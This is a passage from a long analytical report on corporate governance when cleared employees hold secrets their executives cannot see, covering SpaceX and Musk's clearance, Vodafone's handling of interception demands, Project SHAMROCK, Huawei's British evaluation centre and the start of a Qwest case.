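Pentagon officials were also afraid of Musk, whom President-elect Donald Trump had just chosen to help lead an effort to cut the federal bureaucracy. Two of them said senior leaders had told staff not to discuss the matter, to avoid becoming his targets. An employee who sides with the government against a powerful employer needs officials who are willing to act, and in late 2024 some were avoiding the matter.

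### Going outside the company

Much of what the SpaceX staff complained about, such as missing travel details, was probably unclassified, so they could report it without revealing secrets. The law also gives them some protection. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code forbids defense contractors from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of law or regulation related to a Pentagon contract. She can report to Congress, an inspector general or the officials who oversee the contract, among others. Reports to a manager whose job includes dealing with misconduct also count, so the law might have covered Miller's email.

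An employee who suffers reprisals must first complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the department denies her relief or takes too long, she can sue the company in federal court. She may eventually get her old job back or receive back pay, but she could be out of work in the meantime.

Her protection is weaker if the complaint concerns work for an intelligence agency. Section 4701 excludes such disclosures by the agencies' contractors. They fall under section 3234 of title 50, which protects lawful reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees but leaves enforcement to the president. SpaceX launches satellites for the Space Force and is helping to build a constellation of spy satellites, so two colleagues who report the same misconduct could have different rights depending on which program they work on.

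She could also lose her clearance. Agencies are not allowed to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but after *Egan* she would struggle to persuade a court to examine an agency's reasons. Or the company could move her to other work, which would end her need to know about a program without affecting her clearance. She would then have to prove that the transfer was a punishment.

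If her complaint does involve classified information, her lawyer may need a clearance too. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reported on Mark Zaid, who represents whistleblowers and lost his clearance after a presidential memorandum singled out him and 14 others. Zaid called this political retribution and said it jeopardized his ability to represent clients in sensitive cases. A federal judge granted him a preliminary injunction, so courts will sometimes intervene, but he had to sue the government to get it.

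### Who decided, and what Musk still controlled

The public record doesn't show who at SpaceX made the main decisions on its compartmented programs. Presumably the government customer set the requirements, and managers and engineers with the right access decided how to meet them. Security staff also had some influence over who could take part. SpaceX's job advertisement *Sr. Industrial Security Analyst (MDSO)* puts the analyst in charge of personnel security for missions that include SCI and SAP work, from screening candidates to submitting their paperwork to the customer. The analyst could therefore affect who advises on a program that the chief executive cannot discuss. Another SpaceX advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* (2026), describes a post that involves working with both mission managers and government representatives.

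Musk still controlled nearly everything those programs depended on. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus it filed in 2026 before going public, describes him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only holders of Class B shares can remove him from the board or these posts, and he was to hold a majority of those shares after the offering. A cleared manager can withhold a satellite's details from Musk, but Musk can still cut the manager's budget, reassign the manager's engineers or appoint a new manager.

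He also has great influence over what gets launched. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In its prospectus, SpaceX warns that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because it wants to build computing capacity in orbit.

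In October 2026, *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026) relayed a Politico report that SpaceX planned to retire its Falcon 9 rocket in favor of the larger Starship, which many military satellites aren't designed to fit. The Space Force had tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them. A senior Space Force official played down the problem. The report doesn't connect the decision with anyone's clearance, and SpaceX's stated reason, that Starship will be more efficient and profitable, is enough to explain it. But the decision shows how much power the company's leaders have over satellites whose purpose they may not be allowed to know.

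There is no documented case of Musk making a bad decision because he lacked compartmented information. This is only weak evidence that the arrangement works, since the details of such a mistake would probably be classified. But a launch company can probably cope with the arrangement fairly well, because most of its staff can prepare a rocket if they know the payload's size, weight and orbit, and only a few need to know what the satellite does. Musk also knew that the classified programs existed, so he could plan for the revenue and staff involved.

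The reported harms concern trust and compliance. SpaceX executives assured the Pentagon that they kept Musk out of the most sensitive discussions, but Pentagon officials worried that he had joined some anyway. Nine countries raised security questions about him with US defense officials over three years. Israel's defense ministry called him "a wild card" in early 2023 and did not allow SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, into the country until 2024. Giving Musk full compartmented access would not have reassured these governments, because they feared that he might pass on what he knew.

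### Musk's access since 2025

It is unclear whether Musk still has less access than some of his staff. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a president can grant a clearance to anyone, even if other officials object. Musk led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In a letter to SpaceX that February, Blumenthal (2025), a Democratic senator, argued that Musk's control of a Treasury payment system almost certainly gave him nonpublic information about SpaceX's competitors. The same month, Musk wrote that he had clearances "that themselves are classified" (Marcus, *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*). If this is true, he may have gained some compartmented access by then, or the newspapers' sources may not have known about all of his access.

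Government Executive (2025) noted that a clearance is usually a private matter between its holder and the government. Employees and shareholders therefore can't easily check what a chief executive may see. The New York Times sued for a list of Musk's clearances and won in October 2025. Judge Denise Cote found that the public had an interest in knowing whether the leader of SpaceX held the appropriate clearances, according to the Justice Department's summary, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency* (2025). She also found that he had little privacy left to protect, because he had publicly discussed his clearance, his drug use and his contacts with foreign leaders.

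But in March 2026, she let the government redact two entries on national security grounds. The Justice Department's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) describes them as categories of security clearances and quotes her as saying that, to the court's knowledge, Musk had not publicly disclosed the information. The redactions are consistent with his claim to have classified clearances, but they don't prove it. The Times made its request in September 2024, so even a complete list might not cover access he received under Trump.

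The three federal reviews appear to have produced no public findings. In December 2024, the journalist Jacob Silverman requested the final report of the Pentagon intelligence office's review. The tracking page for his request, *Elon Musk Security Clearance Review* (Silverman, 2024), gave no estimated completion date. In May 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the files on Musk's vetting, including any assessment of foreign influence.

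Musk left DOGE at the end of that month (CNA, 2026, *Musk returns to US government for Pentagon war study*) and fell out publicly with Trump in early June. By September 2026 he was advising the administration again, this time on a Pentagon study (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). The study covers automated and AI-powered weapons, and SpaceX could benefit from its recommendations (McQue and Bowman, 2026, *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*). An adviser can be read in to particular secrets for a study without gaining access to his own company's compartmented programs, so the appointment doesn't show whether Musk can now see the work his staff once had to keep from him.

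SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired Musk's AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok models and already owned X. In its prospectus, SpaceX warns investors that it could lose classified work if it or "certain of our employees" cannot obtain or keep the necessary clearances. That warning does not mention Musk's own clearance, and neither does a separate warning about the company's dependence on him, which covers his death, disability or reduced involvement.

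SpaceX also supplies computing power to other AI companies. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's data centers, though either side can end the agreement early. If an intelligence agency learned of a threat to those data centers, it could brief cleared employees at both companies, but the two chief executives might not be allowed to hear the details.

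## Telecom operators: interception staff who may not tell their managers

When a government agency wants a customer's calls or records, a few cleared employees at the telephone company handle the demand. In many countries it is a crime for them to tell their manager, who may not know that the state has asked for a wiretap. Elon Musk, by contrast, knew that SpaceX had classified programs.

The fullest public account of this comes from Vodafone, a British group whose national companies each operate under a license from the local government. It published its *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), set off a public argument about what phone companies were doing for intelligence agencies. The next edition, *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015), covers 28 countries and describes how the group tries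 to govern work that its own directors cannot see.

### What the cleared staff may not say

Most of the demands are for either interception, which gives an agency the content of calls and messages as people send them, or communications data, such as who called whom, when and from where.

In each national company, a few employees deal with the agencies. They usually hold high-level clearances, and Vodafone says they may not discuss any aspect of a demand "with their line management or any other colleagues". They may not even reveal that a demand has arrived. In some countries they must also hide that the company has the equipment to carry one out. An employee who breaks these rules, even by confiding in a manager, can go to prison, and the company can lose its license.

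Even the cleared staff process demands "blind", with little or no knowledge of what an agency is investigating or why it wants a particular person's data. They do not see all of the government's internal approval process and cannot tell whether the agency is acting for another country.

In the case of the doubtful supplier, the security chief knows the reason for her advice but is not allowed to give it, whereas at a phone company possibly nobody knows the reason for an interception. Clearing the chief executive would therefore achieve less than it seems to. Even if the law let the staff tell him everything they knew, he would learn little more than a phone number and the legal power the agency was using.

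Most demands would not interest a chief executive anyway, and he would not read them all. In Italy, Vodafone received 36,544 interception demands in 2022, about 100 a day, and another 111,466 demands for communications data, according to its *Government assistance demands reporting* (2023). The secrecy matters for the rare demand he would want to stop, such as one aimed at an opposition politician just before an election.

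### Rules for cases that directors cannot see

Vodafone's executives cannot decide individual cases, so they set rules in advance. The 2015 report describes a group-wide policy that everyone who works for Vodafone must follow in all dealings with agencies. Staff may give access to customer data only when the law requires it, and may not go beyond what the law requires. They must refuse an agency that acts outside its jurisdiction or legal mandate. For example, if the Italian police want data that a Vodafone company holds in Spain, staff tell them to go through the Spanish government.

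The policy has two exceptions. In an emergency such as a kidnapping, staff may help at once if the agency has the legal authority to ask, but the agency must send a formal demand soon afterwards. Staff may also do more than the law requires if refusing would put employees at risk. This second exception is humane, but an agency willing to threaten staff could use it to get something the policy would otherwise deny.

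Senior lawyers advise each national company on local law and the group's principles. They can help the cleared staff most if they are allowed to see the demand. Where secrecy rules prevent that, they can only advise on the law in general, and the cleared employee has to apply that advice to the demand alone.

In its *Country by Country Disclosure of Law Enforcement Assistance Demands 2018-19*, Vodafone says executives "at the most senior level" oversee its general approach, but concedes that individual directors will have limited knowledge of specific demands and of the systems and processes for meeting them. The group's security and audit teams review the overall procedures. A disclosure officer oversees the published figures, but typically does not learn the context of any demand either.

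An uncleared board can lawfully do all this because it can approve rules without knowing any secrets. The board of an AI company that stores users' conversations could do the same. Before an agency first asks for someone's chats, the board could decide which kinds of demand staff must refuse, which lawyer they should consult and who will check that they followed the procedure.

### What the rules catch and miss

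Staff can use rules of this kind to catch a demand that is visibly defective, for example because it lacks the right authorization or comes from an agency with no power to make it. An employee who has to refuse can also tell an insistent official that head office forbids her to comply. That is probably easier than defending her own judgment, although Vodafone warns that staff who reject a demand during unrest can still be in danger.

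The rules don't prevent a demand that is valid in form but made for a bad purpose. Suppose an agency wants to find a journalist's sources and gets a proper warrant for her phone that lists only her number. The staff would check the paperwork and comply. Vodafone admits it cannot assess whether an agency will use the information lawfully.

It also says it challenges demands that seem disproportionate. But whether a demand is proportionate depends on its purpose, which the staff don't know, so they mostly have to judge by how much data it covers, which can mislead them. Police investigating a murder may have good reason to ask about every phone that connected to a particular mast, whereas the demand for the journalist's records covers only one person.

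Directors can look at the totals where the law allows, but these are hard to interpret because a single warrant can cover several people, each with several devices and accounts. In Vodafone's example, one warrant against five people could count as more than 100 separate instances of access. Vodafone reports that interception demands to its South African company fell from 1,433 in 2021 to 390 in 2022, but cautions that year-to-year changes are not a reliable guide to what agencies are doing. A director who saw that fall could not tell whether the police had become more restrained or had only changed how they wrote their warrants.

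Managers also can't easily supervise the cleared staff. If a staff member gives an agency more than it is entitled to, her manager isn't allowed to ask about the case, and the agency has no reason to complain. An audit of procedures might find that she skipped a step, but only if she left a record that the auditors are allowed to read.

In a few countries, the law gives agencies a direct link to the network. The company receives no demand, so its staff have nothing to check or refuse, and the rules above become irrelevant. Vodafone has urged governments to change these laws. Where it can, it also follows a European technical standard that keeps an agency's monitoring center separate from the operator's network.

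### How Vodafone's account has changed

Vodafone used the same words about line management in 2014 and 2015. In a later version of its statement, it said only that the employees "can't discuss any aspect of a demand received", without mentioning managers. The current statement leaves out both the ban on discussion and the limits on directors' knowledge. Instead, Vodafone says that local teams of specialists and lawyers make sure its help is lawful, and that there is a "line of oversight" to two sub-committees of its executive committee and to the group's board.

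The board probably still cannot examine individual demands, though someone who read only the current statement might think it can. A ban on discussing any aspect of a demand covers managers whether or not the company mentions them, and in its 2023 report Vodafone still said that the details of individual demands were highly confidential. Compared with the older statement, Vodafone is now more specific about which bodies are responsible but less candid about how little they can see.

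The rules seem to have become more detailed. Vodafone's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes a global standard with procedures for scrutinizing every request, and says the company will challenge any it considers too broad, poorly targeted or disproportionate. Vodafone also promises special human rights training for the employees who handle or oversee demands. The training is sensible, since the cleared employee may be the only person at the company who can object to a particular demand. Vodafone acknowledges in the same report that it is less able to monitor the effects on human rights in countries where it is not allowed to publish the number of demands.

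### Australia's Assistance and Access Act

In Vodafone's account, the employer created the cleared employee's job for this purpose. But critics of Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 feared that an agency could bypass the employer by ordering an individual engineer to weaken a product and forbidding him to tell anyone at the company.

The act created three ways for agencies to get technical help from communications companies. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice requires a company to use an ability it already has, although Vodafone describes this as voluntary too. A technical capability notice, which needs the approval of two ministers, can require a company to build something new. According to Vodafone's summary, the help must be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible, must relate to an offense with a maximum sentence of at least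 three years in prison, and must not endanger the security of users in general.

The Australian government replied that the critics had misread the law. It said agencies would serve notices on the company, not on people in their capacity as employees, and that an individual could receive one only if he was in business on his own.

The government's reply is a good answer to the fear that an agency will recruit an engineer against his employer. At a well-run software company, such an engineer would also have to get any weakness he inserted past the colleagues who review each change to the code. But the reply does not settle who at the company will find out about a notice, since a notice addressed to a company still has to reach a person there. Vodafone's national companies formally receive the demands, and their managers can still be unaware of them.

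### Project SHAMROCK

American telegraph companies had no rules like Vodafone's when they took part in a program code-named SHAMROCK. From August 1945 to May 1975, they gave the government copies of most telegrams that left the United States. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, called SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

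During the Second World War, military censors could lawfully read all international telegrams. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for them. An official at ITT flatly refused. A vice president of Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one that failed to cooperate. ITT's president agreed the same day, on the condition that the attorney general found the program legal, and RCA's president was willing on similar terms.

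The Communications Act of 1934 restricted the disclosure of messages, and the companies' lawyers all advised them not to take part. According to the Church Committee, the executives were apparently willing to ignore that advice if the attorney general would protect them. The committee found no proof that he promised to in 1945, but all three companies had joined by early October.

The companies were also afraid of their own employees, whose union often reported even minor breaches of the rules. The following March, an Army officer wrote that only two or three people at RCA and at Western Union knew of the operation. This secrecy made the program much larger. A former RCA executive testified that if the company had picked out only the messages the Army wanted, its staff would have seen whom the Army was targeting. RCA therefore handed over everything, according to the House Committee on Government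 Operations' report *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*.

By 1947 the executives wanted firmer guarantees. That December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Harry Truman, that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution. He warned them that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 the Pentagon tried to get Congress to change the law. A Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but the Pentagon did not want an open debate, and the bill went no further. In 1949 Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, told the companies that the president and the attorney general had approved the program. The Church Committee learned of no later assurances.

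The program ran for another 26 years on the basis of promises that Forrestal had said might not outlast him. According to the Church Committee (1975), the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, and nobody the Senate interviewed at the companies remembered the assurances. Those who knew of the program were mostly mid-level executives in charge of operations. They continued it because they assumed that someone had made a valid arrangement, and no witness could recall senior executives reviewing it. L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who questioned the companies, found just one witness who had helped set the program up, a retired RCA executive. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalled that the man offered no apologies, because the Army had asked for help and that was enough for him.

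The government also had trouble remembering when the program began. Senator Frank Church at first dated it to 1947. Evidence that it began in 1945 turned up in a file that a junior NSA employee had kept until March 1976, when the committee's final report was about to go to press.

The NSA took over the program in 1952. At first its staff sorted the telegrams by hand, looking for foreign targets. During the 1960s RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search them by computer for names on its watch lists. The lists included Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The companies never asked how the NSA used the telegrams, and the NSA never told them. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

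Western Union's international business became a separate company in 1963, and its new leaders had to discover the program for themselves. *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976), a hearing record from the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, includes an account by Thomas Greenish, the company's executive vice president. Early in 1965, he learned of a microfilm machine in the company's operating room. Some 150 to 200 operators worked there, and their supervisors had taught them to use the machine to copy foreign governments' messages. The operators had no security clearances, and the instructions had passed by word of mouth since the war. Nobody on the executive committee knew about the machine, and Greenish could find no document that authorized it. The reverse happened later at Yahoo, where top executives knew the company was scanning users'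 email for the government but the staff below them were kept from knowing.

Greenish said he asked the NSA's representative to produce some authority for the machine, and the man had it taken away instead. NSA documents contradict him. According to the Church Committee, they record that a different vice president found the machine in 1968, and that the NSA courier, when the company questioned him, said he did not know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA went on receiving copies of all the company's messages to one foreign country until 1972, when company officials "discovered" the practice again and stopped it. If all these accounts are right, that was the third time in seven years that the company's leaders had found out about the program.

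Vodafone's rules would have prevented or exposed much of this. Staff required to insist on due legal process should have turned the Army away in 1945, and a written policy would have given later managers a reason to ask for the paperwork, as Greenish did. But the rules would not have revealed that the NSA had begun to search for Americans. The NSA made that change at its own headquarters, after the companies had handed over the tapes, so an employee who processed demands blind could not have noticed it.

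## Huawei's British evaluation centre: cleared employees directed by the state

The British government directed all the work of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), whereas Vodafone's cleared employees answer government demands one at a time, under rules that the company helps to write. HCSEC's team worked for Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. They looked for security flaws in Huawei's products and reported them to the government and to the phone companies that used the products. Huawei paid for all of it, including the team's salaries.

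The centre opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei had won work on a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004 and went on to supply most of the other big British operators. With so much Huawei equipment in use, the government wanted assurance that it did not endanger national security.

The centre's staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must hold, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored their clearances and made sure they signed the Official Secrets Act. The board acknowledged that the staff had corporate responsibilities to Huawei, but said the centre had a "primary obligation" to meet GCHQ's requirements. This was clearer than the US contractor rules, which do not rank an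 outside director's duties.

### The argument over who should employ the staff

In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether staff paid by Huawei could be independent of its headquarters. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ them or, failing that, stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing them. It also asked for an urgent review. Prime Minister Cameron told Parliament that the government had completed the review by December (Cameron, 2013, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*).

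Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, carried out the review. In the published summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest. But he decided that the staff should stay with Huawei, mainly because they needed complete access to its equipment, engineers and source code. Huawei had signed nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also feared that taxpayers could become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its British customers.

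The point about suppliers is the most persuasive, because Huawei cannot waive its suppliers' rights even if it wants to cooperate. The general point about access is weaker. The government might have made access for its own inspectors a condition of Huawei's business in Britain, and putting the staff on Huawei's payroll did not guarantee access.

Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, covering the features that British operators had bought, so the centre failed in 2011 when it first tried to show that the code it was examining matched the software in British networks. Huawei promised the full code only in December 2016. After Huawei sent everything again in 2017, the centre found that all the new packages contained more code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Cleared employees had therefore been examining incomplete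 code from their own company for about six years, during which Darroch praised Huawei's cooperation as exemplary. Huawei's engineers may have thought it reasonable to send only the relevant features.

A government that wanted cleared people to test an AI company's models would similarly have to choose between the company's employees and its own officials. The employees can probably reach the weights and training code already, and they know which colleagues to ask. Visiting officials would have to negotiate for access and might see only what the company chose to show them. But employees can have the same problem if they work at a separate site and rely on headquarters to send them material.

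### Who chose the managers and checked their independence

Darroch gave the committee some of what it wanted. GCHQ could already block appointments by refusing a clearance, and it now took the lead in filling the three most senior posts. It chaired the selection panel, but the choice had to be unanimous, so either GCHQ or Huawei could block a candidate. Huawei's British subsidiary set the terms of employment.

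The process was first used to replace the managing director, Andy Hopkins, who was about to retire. Hopkins had spent 40 years at GCHQ before he joined Huawei. The panel met at GCHQ's London office and picked David Pollington, a security expert from Microsoft, who then traveled to Shenzhen so that Huawei could ratify his appointment. The government complained that the process had taken too long.

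An oversight board began work in early 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and remained chair as chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which took over this work within GCHQ. The deputy chair was an executive director of Huawei, whereas a US proxy board excludes the foreign owner. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei's British subsidiary and the centre itself. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

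Huawei's representatives agreed to each of the published reports, including the most critical ones. Their agreement makes the criticism more credible, since the company could have disputed it. Getting that agreement may also have softened the wording, because the board took account of Huawei's objections that some details were commercially sensitive.

Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence, using staff with Developed Vetting. The auditors checked whether Huawei could unduly influence the centre through money, hiring, purchasing, planning, cooperation or the handling of reports. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or who could get into the building and its computer systems, so they would probably not have noticed someone at Huawei's headquarters reading the centre's files. Government security teams assessed the building separately.

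The first audit found that Huawei's British managers used company criteria to set bonuses for the centre's staff, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. The board rated this a low risk. Its remedy was for the centre's managers to review the amounts in future, but Huawei would still be rewarding the people who were looking for its mistakes.

The managing director's authority over the budget, hiring and purchasing, and with it the centre's independence from Huawei, depended on a letter that Huawei signed and had to keep renewing. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the letter expired on December 20, 2020, and that Huawei was late in issuing the next one. Huawei had issued it by the time the report came out in June, and the board was satisfied that the gap had done no harm.

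### Who chose what to examine

The operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up the work program together, and one of the NCSC's technical directors signed it off. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. It alone could decide which products mattered to national security.

In practice, the program followed the operators' plans for launching services. When a member of Parliament suggested instructing the centre to examine Huawei's 5G equipment, the government replied that the centre was "a private entity", in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. But the NCSC has described the centre as belonging to Huawei and "directed by NCSC". Both descriptions are defensible, but having a choice between them lets a minister avoid responsibility for what the centre does or fails to do.

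In 2020, a "contractual matter" limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. The board blamed uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament but did not explain what the matter was. It insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain the NCSC. It reported that Huawei "understands" this position but did not say that Huawei agreed with it.

Huawei could also slow the centre's work by sending material late. It had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. In 2019 it missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a review. In 2020 it was late with six of nine hardware requests. The auditors raised the problem year after year, and the board tolerated it because the centre was still getting its work done.

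The annual reports give these figures for the centre's size and output. A product evaluation covers one Huawei product by itself, and a solution evaluation covers products as an operator uses them in its network.

| Year | Staff | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Audit observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | 4 |

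Output fell in 2020 because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building, and the pandemic limited how many could be there at once. The other audit observations that year were about progress meetings the centre had not held and three employees still waiting for clearances, one for more than 12 months.

### Who learned of a flaw first

Since 2012, the centre has reported each flaw at the same time to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But in rare cases, when a flaw is serious enough to matter nationally, the centre can delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protect themselves, as it did in 2019.

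Huawei employees at the centre were then withholding information about a flaw in a Huawei product from their own company. The board did not identify the flaw, but the worst ones it described that year were in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what it called "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. During the delay, Huawei could not start fixing a problem it did not fully understand, and any foreign customers with the same equipment remained exposed. Huawei also had reason to be suspicious, because GCHQ spies on foreign communications and could find an unfixed flaw useful. The board gave a purely defensive reason for the delay, and nothing in its reports suggests another, but Huawei's executives would have found that explanation hard to check.

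The 2019 audit found three reports that had gone out in the wrong order, reaching Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned flaws that the centre rated as low impact. The centre changed its software so that nobody could generate a report for Huawei until one for the government or the operators existed.

A more deliberate delay occurred in 2018, after the oversight board asked the centre to compare two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. The centre held back its report from the NCSC to give Huawei time to produce an improvement plan. The NCSC asked for the report that September because Huawei was making too little progress. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) does not say who agreed to the delay. The NCSC knew that the report was coming, but the delay gave Huawei, which employed the centre's staff, extra time before its regulator saw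 the results.

Apart from the delayed details, it is hard to tell what Huawei's headquarters could not see. Developed Vetting allows frequent access to classified information, but the annual reports do not describe any intelligence GCHQ gave the staff. The clearance may have served mainly to show that the government could trust the staff. Huawei's headquarters received nearly all of their findings and had a director on the board that supervised them.

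The centre could share its findings widely because they came from examining products. The board decided that its annual reports needed no confidential annex. A flaw that an engineer can demonstrate in a laboratory usually has no secret source to protect, unlike an intercepted message. A cleared team that examined the doubtful supplier's equipment might therefore find something it could show the chief executive, even if the reason for looking stayed secret.

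### Whether the staff went easy on Huawei

There is little sign that the centre's staff withheld findings to protect Huawei. In 2016, at the NCSC's request, they wrote a report on the disorderly way Huawei managed its code. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work by the centre and the NCSC confirmed that the problems were real and ran across its product lines. In 2018 the staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. They were clearly willing to embarrass their employer, though this doesn't prove that they reported everything they found.

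They also depended heavily on the government. They had to keep their clearance to keep their jobs, and the centre removed three recruits who failed vetting in 2017 and another in 2018. GCHQ helped pick the managers, approved the work and sent in auditors every year, so it supervised the centre's staff more closely than the Pentagon seems to have supervised SpaceX's security staff.

The arrangement made hiring harder. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire, and new staff worked under escort until they received clearance, typically after six months.

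### Whether Huawei's engineering improved

The centre got Huawei to fix many specific problems but did not change how the company wrote software. In its first report, the oversight board said the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 the board could offer only "limited assurance", because the centre had found so much wrong with Huawei's engineering. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

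The 4G base station software shows how uneven the progress was. The older release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The later release had only six copies in two versions, but it still appeared to contain 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had also redefined the names of safe functions to run unsafe ones, which made the code look as if it followed Huawei's security rules when it did not.

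Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing its processes. The board dismissed the promise as a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify. In 2019 the NCSC ordered Huawei to repair the broadband flaws and rewrite the code that caused them. Huawei issued the repair on time, but added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defenses.

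Huawei did better in 2020, when it repaired all the broadband flaws. It also made progress in replacing an outdated operating system that ran on very many circuit boards in British networks. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards. A year later they had dealt with another 35%, 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and 25% remained. But the oversight board found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

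Huawei's leaders received the centre's findings but rejected some and were slow to act on others, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. The oversight board had no authority over Huawei's global plans and could not tell British operators what to buy. The operators gained more from the centre than Huawei did, because they learned what was wrong with their equipment and could design their networks to limit the damage.

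### Sanctions and the end of the oversight board

Employing the staff through Huawei caused another problem, which Darroch's summary does not mention. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, and then its British subsidiary, on a trade blacklist. The centre was part of that subsidiary, so a team with the same clearance as British spies had trouble obtaining testing tools and equipment. On November 1, 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the blacklist.

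By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC had also advised operators to stop buying certain other Huawei products, partly because it doubted that the centre could give enough assurance about equipment Huawei had redesigned to cope with the sanctions. The centre could therefore expect far fewer new products to examine.

The government stopped publishing the centre's annual reports after the one of June 2021. Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, made that decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The centre was still working in Banbury at that point, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

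In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the oversight board had closed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. That October, speaking as a minister, Bryant (2024) told Parliament in *Huawei* that operators still had to meet legal deadlines at the end of 2025 and 2027. In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science department and moved cybersecurity to the culture department, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*.

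It is unclear who now supervises the centre, whether auditors still visit or how many people work there. British networks still contain Huawei equipment, so the centre probably still has products to examine. But without the annual reports, outsiders can no longer see whether Huawei delivers its code on time, who receives the findings first or whether the managing director has a valid letter.

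## Qwest and Yahoo: secrets known at the top and hidden below

At the phone company Qwest and the internet company Yahoo, the chief executives knew about secret dealings with the government, but many of the people who would normally have checked their decisions didn't know. Both companies got into trouble even though their leaders were well informed, so these cases help show which harms come from secrecy itself.

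### Qwest's secret customers

Joseph Nacchio ran Denver-based Qwest from 1997 to 2002 and held a security clearance. His contacts with intelligence agencies began in late 1997, according to court filings described in *Nacchio affects spy probe* (Vuong, 2007). Officials from one agency, including a three-star general, came to Qwest's offices to ask about using its fiber-optic network, and the agency soon concluded that only Qwest could do the work. Nacchio said the agency called whenever Qwest's share price fluctuated and raised concerns about a possible takeover by Deutsche Telekom.

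Some of his senior colleagues knew less. Robin Szeliga, a finance executive who became chief financial officer, could not attend a key meeting with a government official at the Qwest founder's ranch. Burnett and Smith (2007) reported in *Documents* that this was presumably because she had no clearance.

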